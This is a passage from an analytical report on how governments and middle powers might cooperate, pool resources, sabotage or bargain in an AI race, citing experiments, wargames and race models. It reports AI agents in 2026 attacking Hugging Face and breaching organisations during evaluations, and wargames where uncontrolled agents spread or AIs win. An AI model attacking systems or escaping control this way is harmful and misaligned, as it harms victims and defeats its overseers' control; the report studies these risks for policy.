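In the experiments, nobody gained when the group failed, but an AI leader might gain a great deal if its followers failed to unite, and it could pay some of them not to join the others. The game is therefore a better model of losing control of AI, which could hurt the leader too, than of the leader dominating the others.

The finding that doubt about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation may not apply to AI either. Even the smallest possible loss in the experiment, €10, was large enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and all the players knew this. With advanced AI, governments and researchers disagree about whether there will be a catastrophe at all. A government that expects no loss has no reason to make sacrifices to avoid one, even if it knows exactly where the threshold is.

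The formula gives some reason for optimism, because the dividing line depends on the size of the loss as well as on the uncertainty. If the players had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, it would have been at about 158 chips. Each player would then have had a reason to contribute if the others did, even if the threshold could have been anywhere between 100 and 200. Governments that believed AI could kill most of their citizens might therefore cooperate without knowing when the danger would become irreversible, though they would still have to trust one another to contribute.

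The players could also see the wheel, so they knew the odds, whereas nobody can give a government reliable odds for AI. Related experiments suggest that this makes matters worse, as cooperation suffered particularly when players knew neither the threshold nor how likely its possible values were. Groups did better when some members showed early that they were willing to contribute a fair share.

Finally, the students made one decision with a few euros at stake, while governments negotiate for years and can punish a partner that breaks its word. That should help governments cooperate, but they may not be able to tell whether a partner has broken its word, because a developer can train a model in secret. The experiments are good evidence that an uncertain threshold can destroy cooperation among people who all want to avoid the same loss, but they don't show how wide the uncertainty about AI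 is compared with the dividing line.

### Role-played AI crises

Exercises in which people play governments and companies include some features that laboratory experiments leave out, such as unequal players and disagreement about the danger. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams represent states such as the United States and China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all of which want to build radically transformative AI. Its facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 and found that races between the teams were destabilising. International agreements emerged repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold.

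These lessons come from structured interviews that an independent party conducted with the three lead facilitators. The interviews can show that a pattern recurred in the games, but not the share of games in which teams allied, raced or merged. The facilitators also know the game's rules and intended lessons better than anyone, and may remember most clearly the games that confirmed those lessons.

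The American research organisation RAND runs shorter exercises, which show more directly how people respond when they disagree about the source of a danger. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, each lasting two hours with 10 to 16 players. The players acted as senior American officials advising the president during a massive cyberattack. At first the government could not tell who was responsible. About a week later in the scenario, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's computer networks with no known motive.

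The players wanted "very different and mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else, even though they were all playing officials of one government and had the same briefing. Separate governments with their own intelligence services and enemies would probably find it harder to agree. Even after learning who was responsible, many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to AI agents that had already spread so far, and they wished the government had prepared defences and a plan beforehand.

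A companion report, also titled *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), describes six runs of another scenario, Two Moonshots, in which the players disagreed about what to fear. They first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. The definition of AGI is contested, but one version is an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. An American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Advice also depended on how much time the players thought they had, and those who believed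 that the first to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act more aggressively.

Each of these groups wanted a reasonable response to the danger it saw, but a government cannot easily negotiate a joint slowdown with China while obstructing its programme. The players represented only the American side, so these runs provide no count of alliances between states.

The AI Futures Project, which writes AI forecasts and scenarios, also designs exercises in which players represent several sides. One player has described two of them. In the first, an unusually worried and competent American government led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the second, the worried and competent government was China's, which found both American dominance and the risk of extinction unacceptable, and the AIs won easily. The player noted that China had much less leverage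 than the United States. Two games are weak evidence, but the difference makes sense because a leader that fears the technology can slow the race by slowing down itself, while a follower first has to persuade the leader.

RAND's programme has grown quickly. Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, involving more than 1,400 hours of play, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. More runs would help show which reactions are common among the people RAND invites, but not how real officials behave when their jobs or their countries are at risk. The designers also choose the crisis, and in the RAND exercises fictional staffs present the players with courses of action. If players often choose to race, this may be partly because the scenario presents racing as an option and gives them an opponent.

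### Whether incidents make the threat specific

Governments may agree on what to fear once an AI system does visible damage. Events in the summer of 2026 partly test this idea. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

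These incidents had known victims, and the companies identified the source. But the incidents did not show how close such systems were to a point of no return. People could also agree that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and still disagree about whether the attack showed that one company had been careless, that American developers were unreliable, or that any developer could lose control of its agents. A government might respond to the first conclusion by penalising OpenAI, to the second by avoiding American models, and to the third by seeking limits on every developer, including its own.

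An incident may also make followers more dependent on the leader. Smith and colleagues report that the players in Robot Insurgency realised the government would need information from whoever owned or operated the affected networks, and that many noted that AI expertise was concentrated in private companies. A foreign government investigating an escaped American agent would face the same problem and have to ask an American company for help.

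The intrusions' effect on governments' views is hard to judge because concern was already growing. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (June 2026) described middle powers as anxious about their cybersecurity because of leaps in AI models, and argued that previous cyber crises had shown they were stronger when they worked together. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later, so it cannot have caused that anxiety, though it may have added to it.

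The clearest international step afterwards came on 25 September, when the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Given its purpose, the channel may have been a response to the summer's events, but it followed a summit that also dealt with trade, and both governments had other reasons to want an agreement. President Trump said the next day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In Britain, the government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on frontier models.

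Not every official action that became public after July was a response to the intrusions. In late September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. More capable models could also explain some of governments' concern. On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety rules, which would have worried governments even if no agent had broken into anything.

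A better test would compare what the same governments were willing to fund or give up before and after July. Statements, including the Finnish-Norwegian call for control of frontier models and developers' pledges to slow down, are weaker evidence. The players who pledged 16 chips, for example, gave eight. So far, the evidence fits a modest effect, in which the incidents gave governments a shared example of loss of control but no shared opponent. The incident channel connects the leading state with its strongest rival and does not unite the followers against the leader.

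Middle powers may find it easier to cooperate on cyber defence than on a response to the American lead. A warning about a flaw in widely used software helps against criminals, foreign intelligence services and escaped AI agents, so countries can share it without agreeing on which of these threats is the greatest.

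## Responding to a lead in capability: catching up, pooling, sabotage and buying access

Governments need few resources to share a warning about flawed software, but catching up with a leader's AI systems takes far more. An agreement among followers does not by itself improve any of their systems. Followers that cannot catch up may still copy the leader, withhold something it needs, threaten its data centres or bargain for access to its models.

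### Why armies are easier to combine than AI capability

Three countries that want to build a stronger model together have to coordinate more closely than three allied armies, which can stay under separate commanders and still force a defender to divide its forces by attacking on three fronts. The countries have to use their chips in the same training run, because training three weak models separately doesn't give them a stronger one. The chips exchange results constantly during training, so they need fast connections and common software. The countries also have to agree on who runs the project, where it keeps the trained model and who may use it.

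Suppose training a frontier model takes 100 units of computing power and three followers have 40 each. None can train one alone. If they pool their chips and lose a tenth of the total to slow connections and duplicated work, they have 108 units, which is enough. If they lose a fifth, they have 96 and fall short. If one member keeps its chips for a national model, the other two have at most 80. If the pool does train a model, its members need more chips to run it, and may quarrel over whose companies and ministries get to use it first.

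Data is easier to pool, because a country that shares a copy keeps the original. According to *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), most of the data behind frontier models is already public, and countries outside the United States and China could add specialised data. The blueprint also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in those countries. That figure includes people who have left for American companies, so a joint project could try to recruit from this group but could not count on getting all of them.

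### How much middle powers could pool

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* projects that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it on AI, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match their spending. Paris Peace Forum's *A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development* puts the European Union's AI Factories and planned Gigafactories at a little over €20 billion. That is roughly 3% of the five companies' projected spending for 2026 alone.

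This comparison makes the task look harder than it is, because the companies are also building data centres to serve billions of customers. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a joint project would need about $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier. That is $125 billion a year, or less than a fifth of the five companies' spending in 2026.

Leicht would spend more than half of his total, $275–300 billion, on about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them. He allows $65 billion for staff, many of whom the project would have to hire away from American developers, and $25 billion each for buying existing AI companies and for renting computing power until the data centres are ready. Another $80 billion would go to voters, regions and industries that might otherwise turn against the project. With smaller sums for energy and for access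 to foreign AI agents, the items add up to $486–511 billion. Leicht says he is not an expert on chips or data centres and claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

The *Blueprint* is more hopeful than Leicht. It concludes that Europe and its potential partners probably have, plan or could soon obtain enough computing power to produce frontier models in the next few years. But it adds that they would probably need significantly more investment to keep up afterwards, which accounts for much of the difference between the two assessments. Leicht's estimate includes the computing power needed for experiments to improve the models and for AI agents that would do much of the research. By his standard, the five planned Gigafactories, with a little over 100,000 chips each, would together have about a sixth of the chips required.

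Leicht himself expects governments to refuse. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), he says that no treasury would gladly pay for a project with no clear way to recover the money, and that the price rises by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate it would double in two and a half years. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely members, and that Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably prefer to keep their own arrangements with Washington.

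A cheaper method of building AI would change these sums. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* suggests that middle powers research alternatives together, for example in AI for robots. Leicht thinks a developer with more chips and staff would probably find any such method first. Even if a joint project found one, it would have to keep the method secret long enough to benefit, which is difficult with researchers from many countries.

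Governments have not yet committed anything like these amounts. In October 2026, 20 countries and the European Union signed a statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as "just a call to action" and notes that Britain did not sign it.

### Chokepoints and copying

Followers may also be able to slow the leader. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Leicht proposes that members of a joint project threaten to withhold these machines, along with certain raw materials and memory chips, if Washington stops Nvidia from selling to them. The members would only have to persuade the United States that it would lose more by stopping the project than by tolerating it. Nvidia would have reason to lobby Washington for the project, since it needs those supplies and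 wants more customers.

The threat has weaknesses. Machines that ASML has already delivered would keep working for some time, so an embargo would slow growth in the chip supply but leave American companies with the computing power they already have. ASML also needs American parts, and Washington could respond by reducing military or intelligence cooperation. The memory chips come largely from South Korea, which Leicht doubts would join an embargo. A government that uses its leverage to protect a joint project cannot also use it to bargain for access to American models.

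Copying has so far done more to keep followers close to the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind the United States and estimates that it would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers so closely. Besides distilling American models, Chinese developers can adopt methods that American companies have shown to work, buy similar training data for less, read published research and benefit from leaks or theft. The larger estimate is less certain because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without American work to copy.

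80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* similarly finds that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Epoch AI's chip supply figures imply a ratio closer to seven. By either estimate, the lag is short for such a large difference in resources. Another reason for this besides copying, according to ChinaTalk, is that each improvement in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the one before, so even a large advantage in chips may yield only a few improvements.

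For a country without its own AI developer, the most important lag is how far open-weight models trail the leading models. In the June interview, Leicht estimated this lag at about four months and expected it to grow. The estimates for China are longer but may measure something different, so the difference does not show that the lag grew over the summer.

Followers can copy only what they can observe. If American developers kept their best models for internal use, or acted together against distillation, the lag could grow even if Chinese researchers worked as well as before. Leicht therefore argues that a "fast-follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier, is least useful when a country needs it most. The follower can't copy the best models if Washington restricts them, and the country can buy access for less if it doesn't. He is probably too dismissive, because a model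 slightly worse than the leader's still limits how much the leader can charge, and a country can use it while negotiating.

### How quickly the window closes

In the earlier example, a leader with power 10 faced four rivals with 4 each, and any three of them together could outweigh it. Now suppose the leader's power grows by 20% each period and each rival's by 10%.

| Period | Leader | Three rivals together | Four rivals together |
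|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 13.2 | 17.6 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 14.5 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 17.6 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 25.8 |
| 6 | 29.9 | 21.3 | 28.3 |

Three rivals together can outweigh the leader through period 2, and all four can through period 5. After that, no coalition can unless the growth rates change.

Rivals that notice late have fewer options. If a coalition takes two periods to form, rivals that start in period 0 need only three members, but rivals that start in period 1 need all four. Period 3 is their last chance, because a coalition started in period 4 would not be ready until period 6. Yet in period 4 the four rivals together are still 13% stronger than the leader, so a government that compared only current strengths would think it still had time.

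Once a pool needs all four of its members, none of them can leave the work to the others. But each can demand better terms for staying, and the leader can break up the pool by winning over just one of them.

In general, a coalition that starts *k* times as strong as the leader remains stronger for ln *k* / ln(*G*/*F*) periods, where *G* and *F* are the factors by which the leader and the rivals grow each period. With four rivals, the coalition stays ahead for 5.4 periods. A fifth rival of the same size would extend this to 8. With four rivals still, raising their growth from 10% to 15% would extend it to 11, so followers may gain more by learning to copy or pool effectively than by recruiting another member. If the leader's growth rose to 30% instead, the four rivals would stay ahead for only 2.8 periods.

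Whether the window is closing depends on this difference in growth. A follower that stays six months behind an exponentially improving leader is growing at the same rate, so its relative strength doesn't fall. If the Chinese lag stays at six or seven months, the example overstates China's relative decline. But the same lag matters more when progress is faster. If the leader's capability doubles every year, a rival six months behind is about 71% as capable. If it doubles every four months, the rival is about 35% as capable.

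*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the leader will pull further ahead once AI has automated most AI research, because the best AI will then produce the fastest improvements. This is the strongest reason to expect that rivals will have limited time to respond. The prediction is less certain if research is limited by computing power for experiments, if the leader's secrets leak, or if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

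### Models of an AI race

The growth example assumes that everyone wants to go faster, but economists and philosophers have also modelled when competitors would choose to be careful. The earliest such model is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival.

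If two teams know each other's capability and the leader, ahead by *d*, chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than *s* − *d*. Its expected payoff is then less than *s* − *d*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader lowers its safety to 0.5 to stay ahead, which gives an even chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.3, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

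In this model, adding more teams can increase the danger. Knowing more about rivals' progress can also increase it, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to neglect safety. The teams choose separately and cannot form coalitions.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states, each of which chooses to race or to pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses has safe AI and can still win, though it is less likely to if its rival races. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a disaster, each state loses *C*, which can be greater than 1.

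If its rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing too when

*C* ≥ *Wqb*/0.15 − 1,

where *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *b*, between 0 and 1, measures how much a state can gain by racing while the other pauses. A similar formula gives the best response to a rival that races. The table applies both formulas with moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build the AI, which makes *b* about 0.53.

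| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | *C* = 0.5 | *C* = 1 | *C* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, loser gets nothing | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both race or both pause |
| 80%, loser gets nothing | Leader pauses, follower races | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
| 80%, loser gets half of what the winner gets | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

Where the table gives two outcomes, both are stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other. A follower that is far behind races unless it greatly fears disaster, because it will probably get nothing if it pauses. It becomes more careful if it can expect half the gains even when it loses. A leader that could credibly promise to share its AI might therefore persuade a follower to slow down without a treaty against racing.

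Roussel and colleagues leave races with more than two states to future work and expect additional players to make restraint less likely. Their model has no coalitions, but one can treat several followers that pool their resources as a single state. Suppose pooling raises the followers' chance of winning from 20% to 50%, with *C* at 0.5 and nothing for the loser. The chance of disaster then rises from about 5%, when only the follower races, to 15%, because both sides now race.

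A pause in the model is more limited than the word suggests, because one of the states still builds the AI in the end. The model also assumes that each state knows how bad a disaster would be, but governments disagree about that. The article has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

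Real competitors can change their minds as they watch each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change how fast they advance their capability at any time, from a standstill to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, which represents safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. Whenever the more capable of the two companies' models is above the threshold, a disaster could end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

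The companies' profits grow at *α* − *β* if both race and at *g*(*α* − *β*) if both keep to the threshold. Both do at least as well by keeping to the threshold when the risk of disaster from racing is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If racing together would raise profits by 4% a year and safety advanced at half the maximum speed, that risk would be 2% a year. Even a risk this high does not ensure restraint, because a company that broke away would also take profits from its rival.

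Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be stable. Faster progress in safety makes restraint more likely but does not rule out a race. Under restraint, the leading company eventually stops until safety or its rival catches up, while the company behind continues to race. A leader may therefore have to give up some or all of its lead to avoid disaster.

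Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, found that information about rivals made races more dangerous. The findings probably differ because a team that decides only once, and learns its rival is close, can only cut safety to stay ahead, whereas companies that can respond repeatedly may hold back because they know the other will notice if they don't. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but their model has only two players and no coalitions.

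Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a simpler game to set out the view they oppose. Two actors, usually states, each choose whether to race. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this overstates the benefit of winning and understates the danger of racing, which could include war as well as loss of control. If those dangers reduced the benefit of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, an actor would get less from racing alone than from mutual restraint, so neither would want to race as long as it trusted the other not to. Racing would still be the best response to a rival that was certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and argue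 that diplomacy and deterrence can influence what a rival does.

Their game has no coalitions either, but they note in a footnote that if AI does not give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, the other countries, at least jointly, could avoid domination and might catch up. None of the four models covers whether those countries would act together.

### Sabotage without an alliance

A follower that can neither catch up nor find allies might threaten to disable the leader's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the major powers can already deter one another this way, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed about to gain lasting dominance through AI, a rival could disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Each state knows this and so has reason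 not to try for dominance. The name recalls nuclear deterrence, but the threat is to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack.

One capable state is enough to threaten sabotage, even if the followers combined are weaker than the leader. Every other follower benefits without helping, while the state that carries out the attack faces the retaliation. This encourages buck-passing, with each state leaving the attack to another. China and Russia might accept the risk of retaliation, but a middle power that depends on the United States for its defence probably would not.

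The main difficulty is knowing when to act. A state would have to recognise that its rival was close to dominance, but improved methods or automated research may leave few signs visible to outsiders. It might start a conflict over an ordinary commercial model if it acted too early, but waiting for proof might mean acting too late. The leader could also misread spying on its project as preparation for an attack.

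Sabotage may only delay the leader. In the growth example, stopping the leader's growth for one period just after period 5 would let the four rivals outweigh it through period 7, a gain of two periods. That could be long enough to negotiate or form a coalition, but the leader would use the time to protect its data centres better. It would also have a reason to hide its work, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain.

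Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the dangers of a race. If governments believe that AI will let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a reason to attack before a rival gets it, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise restraint. Supporters of threatening such attacks reply that states already have this motive and that clear warnings would make miscalculation less likely. But a warning works only if both sides agree on what would trigger an attack, and no such agreement exists.

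A state far from the frontier of AI can still damage a leader's computing power. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. But Iran was already at war with the United States, so the strikes do not show that threatening data centres would deter a leader in peacetime. The data centres were also in smaller countries that had agreed to host them and were less able to retaliate than the United States.

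### Buying access

Most middle powers can neither match the leader nor credibly threaten it, so they have to decide how much access to its models is worth. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) argues that this depends on how fast the frontier is advancing and on the "frontier premium", which is how much better the best systems are than models a country could get cheaply, such as open-source ones. The article calls the four possible combinations Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

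In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. A few American developers have the best systems, which others cannot copy, and Washington has the means and a motive to restrict them, as it briefly did in June 2026. A middle power then needs something that would make the United States reluctant to cut it off, such as a role in the chip supply chain.

A smaller gap would weaken the leader's control, because other countries could use a cheap alternative and lose little. Slower progress would give them more time to adapt. The size of the gap and the speed of progress are partly linked, since spending more on computing power could increase both. Winter-Levy and his co-authors conclude that leverage over the supply chain is worth having in almost every future and most valuable in the dangerous ones. This makes it a sensible investment for a government that cannot tell which future to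 expect. However, only a few countries have a realistic chance of controlling something the leader cannot replace.

More countries could offer to host data centres. In his interview, Leicht suggests that they build the centres quickly and let American companies use the computing power in return for a promise that any model available in the United States will also be available in the host country. He suggests that governments sign these contracts with the companies rather than with Washington, because the companies would then have investments to protect and would lobby the American government against cutting off the host.

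Building a data centre quickly matters more than cheap electricity or tax breaks. In the Carnegie Endowment's financial model, a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. A country that can approve a site and connect it to the grid sooner than its competitors therefore has something valuable to trade, even if its electricity is not the cheapest.

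In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra argues that this bargain would harm Europe because its governments would provide permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks while its industries became more dependent on American developers. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists alignment with an AI superpower as one of four approaches it recommends, since it offers quick access to the best technology without the cost of developing it. But it also warns that junior partners have few options if the superpower's priorities change, and observes that the United Arab Emirates' investments help the United States reinforce its dominance.

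The side that can more easily do without the other gains more leverage. The developer cannot move a finished data centre, and would lose computing power if the host closed it. But the developer can stop sending new chips and build its next site elsewhere. If a host supplies 20% of a developer's computing power, and that total grows by 20% a period while the site stays the same size, the host's share falls to 8% after five periods. A host that wants lasting leverage has to keep adding capacity or secure guarantees while its share is still large.

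An essay from the research organisation Forethought suggests that middle powers combine several kinds of leverage. They would host data centres, use American AI widely enough that developers would lose revenue by cutting them off, and invest in the developers in return for guaranteed access once the companies' shares are publicly traded. An investment helps only if the guarantee is enforceable. A shareholder with 5% of a company gains when profits rise, but cannot make the company defy an export order from its government.

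Forethought therefore argues that middle powers also need a credible alternative. It says that if Washington refused them access, they should be willing to turn to China and, in the extreme case, sell it the chips and chipmaking equipment they now supply to the United States. This threat could strengthen their position if Washington believed it. But many of these countries rely on American protection against China or Russia, so they would be giving up some of their security for better AI. Washington might also retaliate before China had replaced what they lost.

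Even a good bargain is subject to the commitment problem. Forethought suggests that the United States could agree to "kill switches" on its data centres, which would let its allies disable them if it broke its promises. Sabotage would then be part of the agreement instead of a threat. The United States would have to accept a permanent weakness in its most valuable infrastructure, and allies would have to be sure it had not built other data centres without the switches.

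Forethought's most ambitious proposal is for the United States to train its most advanced AI to refuse to attack or subjugate other countries. To rely on this, other countries would have to verify both how the AI was trained and that no future American government could retrain it, replace it or act without it. Forethought acknowledges that such a guarantee might require the United States to give AI permanent control over its armed forces, which Americans would probably reject. It also acknowledges that the longer other countries wait, the less power they will have to demand one.

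## How a leader can divide its rivals with separate offers

A leader might try to break up a pool by offering one member chips, protection or access to its models and offering the others nothing. The reasoning is much the same whether the leader is a state dealing with other governments or a developer dealing with smaller companies.

### Rewarding one opponent or threatening it

Crawford (2011) argues in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* that the wedge strategies most likely to have large effects rely on rewards. In what he calls selective accommodation, a state makes concessions to one opponent while remaining hostile to another. This can work without the opponent changing sides. A state that wants to expand gains enough if potential balancers pass the buck, bandwagon or hide. A state on the defensive can use it to neutralise a lesser opponent that might otherwise join its main one.

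The alternative is confrontation, in which the divider threatens or punishes a member to make it leave the coalition. This often fails because the threat gives the members another reason to stay together. In 1905 Germany challenged French influence in Morocco, partly to show France that British friendship was worth little. Britain supported France, and their general staffs began to discuss fighting Germany together.

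Crawford's example of an expanding power is Germany in 1939. That summer Britain and France were negotiating with the Soviet Union for an alliance against Germany. They wanted Soviet help in defending Poland, but Poland refused to admit Soviet troops, and Britain and France could offer Stalin little except the risk of war. Germany offered him peace for the time being and a share of eastern Europe. Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact on 23 August, with a secret protocol that divided the region between them, and Germany invaded Poland nine days later without having to fight the Soviet Union.

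His defensive example is Britain, which tried in the late 1930s to keep Italy from siding with Germany. In April 1938 Britain agreed to recognise Italy's conquest of Ethiopia if Italy withdrew its troops from Spain. Italy signed a military alliance with Germany a year later anyway. It stayed out of the war in September 1939 but joined in June 1940, when France was close to defeat. British concessions may have helped delay Italy's entry, but Italy's armed forces were also unprepared, so it is hard to say how much the concessions achieved.

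Germany succeeded largely because it could give away other countries' territory. Many of Italy's demands came at the expense of Britain's ally France, which refused them. More generally, a state trying to divide its rivals may disagree with its own allies about who the main enemy is, whom to isolate, and whether to accommodate or coerce, according to CNA's *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (2022), a summary of a talk by Crawford. For example, if the United States offered China advanced chips to loosen its ties with Russia, Japan and Taiwan would probably object.

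The target must also believe the offer. *The Power to Divide* (Crawford, 2022) concludes that dividers do best when they credibly accommodate their enemies' allies or likely allies. Its evidence comes from diplomacy around the two world wars, when governments often had to choose sides within months. Followers in an AI race can wait longer, so an offer may have less effect on them. Recent cases are also less studied. *Designing Wedge Strategies* (Yin, 2025) notes that scholars have largely overlooked how the United States uses such strategies towards China and Russia.

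Izumikawa disputes Crawford's claim that rewards work better than coercion, citing historical cases that contradict it. He argues that dividers usually prefer rewards but turn to coercion when the target's conduct seems to put them in grave danger. He explains this through reward power, the ability to give the target something it wants. In the 1950s the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, hoped that pressure on China would make it ask the Soviet Union for more help than Moscow would give. Washington had ruled out the obvious reward, recognising China's communist government. China and the Soviet Union fell out around the end of the decade, but they also disagreed about ideology, borders and nuclear weapons, so the split is weak evidence that pressure works.

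### What it costs to win over one rival

Suppose a leader gains 10 if nobody stops it, while its rivals A and B each lose 6. A and B can stop it only by acting together. The leader could not compensate both from its gain, because their combined loss is 12. But it needs only one of them to stand aside, so it can pay A just over 6, keep almost 4 and leave B with a loss of 6.

The leader can win A over with a smaller offer if A has a private rivalry with B. If A gains 2 from B's loss of 6, perhaps because they have a border dispute and B will now be weaker, A's own loss of 6 falls to 4 overall, so an offer worth just over 4 is enough. The *rivalry coefficient* is the share of another follower's loss that a follower counts as its own gain. Here it is 2/6, or a third. If it were 1, A would lose nothing overall and would stand aside without an offer.

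Division fails if either rival can stop the leader alone, because the leader then has to pay both of them a total of 12, which is more than it gains. Rivalry between A and B helps the leader most when it can leave one of them unpaid. It might not help here, because if A gains only when B ends up worse off, paying B in full removes that gain, and the leader must again pay A 6.

A leader can break up a pool that needs all its members by winning over one of them. States that each control a chokepoint are harder to divide, because the leader needs every one of them. If the Netherlands and Japan each made something essential to American chip supplies, Washington would have to satisfy both.

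B might try to outbid the leader. Even if the leader gave A its whole gain of 10, A would be only 4 better off after its own loss of 6, so B could keep A in the coalition by offering it slightly more than 4. B would still do better than if it lost 6. But B would then lose about 4 by staying and 6 by leaving, so the leader could win it over for about 2. Whatever the three agree, two of them can do better by making another deal. Followers would therefore need a binding agreement before the leader starts making offers.

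### Exclusive contracts

Economists have studied separate offers mainly in connection with monopoly. From the 1950s, scholars of the Chicago school argued that a company could not profitably use exclusive contracts just to keep a competitor out, because customers would demand full compensation for losing the choice. But *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) and a later paper that developed its model (Segal and Whinston, 2000) showed that a seller may need to compensate only some of its customers, even though the contracts harm all of them.

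*Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011) gives a simple version with an established seller, a newcomer with lower costs, and two buyers. The newcomer can profit only if it sells to both buyers. Each buyer gets 500 points if the newcomer enters the market and 165 if it stays out, so a buyer wants at least 335 to sign an exclusive contract with the established seller. The established seller earns 500 if the newcomer stays out and 50 if it enters, so it can spend up to 450 on contracts.

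If the seller has to make both buyers the same offer, it can afford to pay them at most 225 each, not 335, and the buyers do better if both refuse. But neither wants to refuse alone, because a buyer that refuses while the other signs gets neither the newcomer nor the payment. If the seller can make different offers, it can pay one buyer 336 and the other nothing.

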